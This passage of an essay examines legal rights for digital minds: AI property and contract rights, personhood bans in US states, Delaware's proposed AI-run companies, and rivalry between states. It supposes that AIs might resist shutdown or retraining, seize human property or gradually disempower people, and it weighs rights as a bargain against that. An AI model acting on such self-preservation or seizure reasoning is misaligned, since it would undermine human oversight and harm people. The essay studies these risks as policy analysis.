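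| The minds themselves | Are safest, but still need power and parts | Lose the ability to switch minds off |

Custody could also be used to enforce the law. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) suggests that a judge might bar a lawbreaking AI from using compute. This would work only if every host obeyed. Having many hosts subject to such court orders looks safer than having one, because no single owner could cut everyone off from compute.

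A court order is only useful if somebody carries it out. In a fully automated economy, the guards at the data centre would be robots, and the technicians would be digital minds running in a similar data centre. A minister who legally owned every data centre would control them only as long as those minds obeyed.

### The case for letting digital minds own property

Law professor Salib and philosopher Goldstein (2026) argue in the *Virginia Law Review* that giving AI systems some rights would make people safer. They start from a standoff between people and powerful AIs with different goals. The AIs can expect people to switch them off or retrain them, and people can expect the AIs to resist. Each side does best by disabling the other permanently, even though the fight would harm both.

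Salib and Goldstein would give such AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue people who harm them. In a summary for the Institute for Law & AI, they point out that companies and nation-states already have these rights. *Beyond Control*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum about their proposal, explains that they don't rely on a promise to leave AIs alone because people might break it as soon as it became expensive to keep, whereas trade gives both sides something to lose every year.

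A simple condition shows when a digital mind would prefer to trade:

$$\frac{v}{r} > G - C$$

Here *v* is its yearly gain from trading with people, *r* is its discount rate, *G* is what it could seize, and *C* is its expected loss from fighting. Suppose *G* is 100 and *C* is 30, so it would gain 70 by attacking. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, trade that brings in 10 a year is worth 200, which is more than it would gain by attacking. If trade brings in only 2 a year, it is worth 40, which is less.

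The argument therefore depends on people continuing to have something worth buying. Human work might be worth only the compute it saves, which could be very little. People would also own land and hardware to rent out, but a digital mind could seize these. AXRP's podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025) covers the worry about comparative advantage, how to tell one AI from another, and whether companies could profitably make AIs with rights. A company that can't keep a mind's earnings would need another way to recover the cost of training it, such as a loan the mind repays.

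A digital mind that owns property can pay damages and has a reason to avoid them. It may also work harder if it keeps some of what it earns. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, a short version of a second article by Salib and Goldstein, argues that property and contract rights would lead to better economic outcomes. This is plausible for minds with lasting goals that money can advance, such as emulations, but much less so for an artificial agent trained to care only about its current task.

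While fees stayed above running cost, the rights would also cost human owners about $3.5 trillion a year if a billion minds each kept $3,500 a year. Differences in saving would matter more in the long run. Suppose digital minds start with 1 per cent of all capital, earn 30 per cent a year on it and reinvest 95 per cent of those earnings, while people earn the same return and reinvest half. Ignoring wages, the minds would own half of all capital after about 34 years. Human wealth would have grown roughly 160-fold by then, but people would no longer own most of the capital.

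Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, consider such an outcome a disaster. They argue that almost any right granted to AI starts a slide towards people losing power, and that companies made up only of machines would speed it up. They would require human control of every AI system, registration, and decisions that people can read in court. AI Frontiers shares the concern about AIs gathering wealth, but notes that a sufficiently powerful AI might do that without any legal rights. Hoel and Aguirre's objection has less force once people can no longer enforce such rules, which is the situation that most worries Salib and Goldstein.

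Copying also undermines legal responsibility. Claudio Zucca's *Personhood for AI Entities*, as described in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), points out that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can divide a business among many of them. If a company with $10 million causes $5 million of harm, the victim can recover the full amount. If the owner first splits the company into a thousand entities with $10,000 each, the victim may get only $10,000. Many entities may also run on the same model, so one defect could make them all cause harm at once. Zucca finds that the model's developer is best able to prevent this but bears only a small part of the cost under current rules.

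### The law in late 2026

AI systems have no legal rights or duties of their own under American law. Four states have gone further and banned AI personhood: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in April 2026. Legislators have introduced similar bills in twelve states since 2022.

The early laws against AI personhood were mainly a response to campaigns for the rights of animals and nature. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids any government body to grant or recognise legal personhood in artificial intelligence, plants, bodies of water or the weather. Tennessee's law is about machines and, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849*, excludes AI, algorithms, software and hardware from the meaning of "person" in the state's laws.

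Newer bills also deny that AI is conscious. Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, as introduced, would declare AI systems "nonsentient". Similar bills would stop them from marrying, owning property or holding corporate office. *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports that Oklahoma's House passed its own bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. In Kentucky, Representative Adrielle Camuel has proposed a law that would also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

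These laws change little for now, since AI already had no rights. AI Frontiers explains that their main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood on their own. The laws don't settle whether an AI may run a company that is itself a legal person.

Delaware may test this with a draft bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), which would create an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, managed by an AI agent. The company could sue, be sued and hold property. Courts would presume that the agent intended the foreseeable results of its actions, which would avoid arguments about what it was thinking.

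An AIC would have its own legal identity but would still be far from a self-owning mind. Each one must have a single owner, either a person or an ordinary company, who is entitled to the profits. One AIC can't own another. The owner must provide enough capital and be able to terminate the agent, so custody of the agent stays with the owner. The whole trial would end after 30 months.

Delaware's Secretary of State and the head of Norm Ai, the company leading the project with the state, defend the plan to test a new legal entity for AI agents. Writing in Fortune, they argue that AI-run business will otherwise move offshore, beyond the reach of any court (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026, *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*). Their point is reasonable, but both have an interest in the project. In October, the chairman of the House Oversight Committee asked Delaware's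 governor for documents about it, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Quinn (2026) reports in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* that the bill was still a draft on November 19. Quinn also describes a San Francisco shop where an AI agent called Luna has set prices, ordered stock and hired staff since April, so this kind of business has already started without the new law.

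### Would human property survive?

Hanson expects people to keep their property even when digital minds are faster and far more numerous, because the minds would need courts and contracts to protect them from one another. If they seized what people owned, other owners would have reason to fear being next. He compares people in such a society to today's retirees, whom workers don't rob even though they own a great deal and couldn't defend it by force. Similarly, Norway's oil fund owns about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares and doesn't depend on the country's army to receive its dividends.

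The opposing view is that owners without power eventually lose what they own. Societies have often taken property from one group while protecting property in general. Under federal law, Native American land holdings in the United States fell from 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934. Meanwhile, American courts kept protecting the titles of settlers, who had little reason to think their own land would be taken next.

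Hanson's argument therefore depends both on secure property law and on digital minds believing that an attack on human owners would spread to them. They are more likely to believe this if they own shares in the same funds as people and use the same courts, and less likely if the law puts people in a separate category, even a privileged one, because people would then be easy to single out. Retirees are also a poor comparison in one respect. Most workers have parents and expect to grow old, whereas an artificial agent will never become human, although an emulation might remember being human.

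Human property could be taken legally. An extra tax of 3 per cent a year on human holdings would leave them worth 78 per cent less after 50 years than they would be without the extra tax. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that laws written by AI could become too complicated for people to follow. The speed of digital minds makes this harder to prevent. Minds running a thousand times faster than people would experience 20,000 years in two human decades, far longer than any legal system has lasted.

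### Rivalry between states

A country that protected its people by restricting copying or automation could fall behind one that didn't. Suppose two countries start with equal output, and one doubles its output every year while the other grows by 2 per cent a year. If the first spent 1 per cent of its output on weapons after five years, the second would have to spend 29 per cent to match it. Binder adds that an automated country wouldn't need a large population to field a powerful army.

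Drago and Laine think the same rivalry would discourage a country from taxing AI to fund a basic income. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people could end up with the least power in the strongest economies. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* argues that nations without advanced AI of their own might permanently lose their economic and political leverage.

A country that falls behind may still avoid defeat. Nuclear weapons let a much weaker country deter invasion, at least until its rival finds a defence against them. More cautious countries would also have their best chance to agree on limits while the fast-growing country still needed their chips.

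States could agree to limit how much hardware each may run, set a minimum tax on it, or restrict how fast minds may be copied. Hardware is the easiest to check, because large data centres use a lot of power and few factories make advanced chips. But a limit on power wouldn't cap the number of minds, since chips keep getting more efficient.

Inspections would also have to be frequent. If a cheating country doubled its output every year while other countries' output stayed the same, six months undetected would give it a 41 per cent lead, and one month a 6 per cent lead. Binder doubts that a ban could last, because even if the United States and China agreed to one, they would have to stop every other country from acquiring the robots and AI. Tax agreements have had similar trouble. More than 130 countries backed a 15 per cent minimum tax on large companies in 2021, but the United States withdrew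 its support in 2025.

A limit that allowed some growth would be easier to keep than a ban, since each country would have less to gain by cheating. Today, someone who is badly governed can sometimes move to a country that wants workers, and the risk of losing people gives governments a reason to behave better. If no country wanted workers, few would take in people who left. The treaty that set the limit could also guarantee a minimum income in every member state, which could replace some of that protection if each government could check that the others were paying it.
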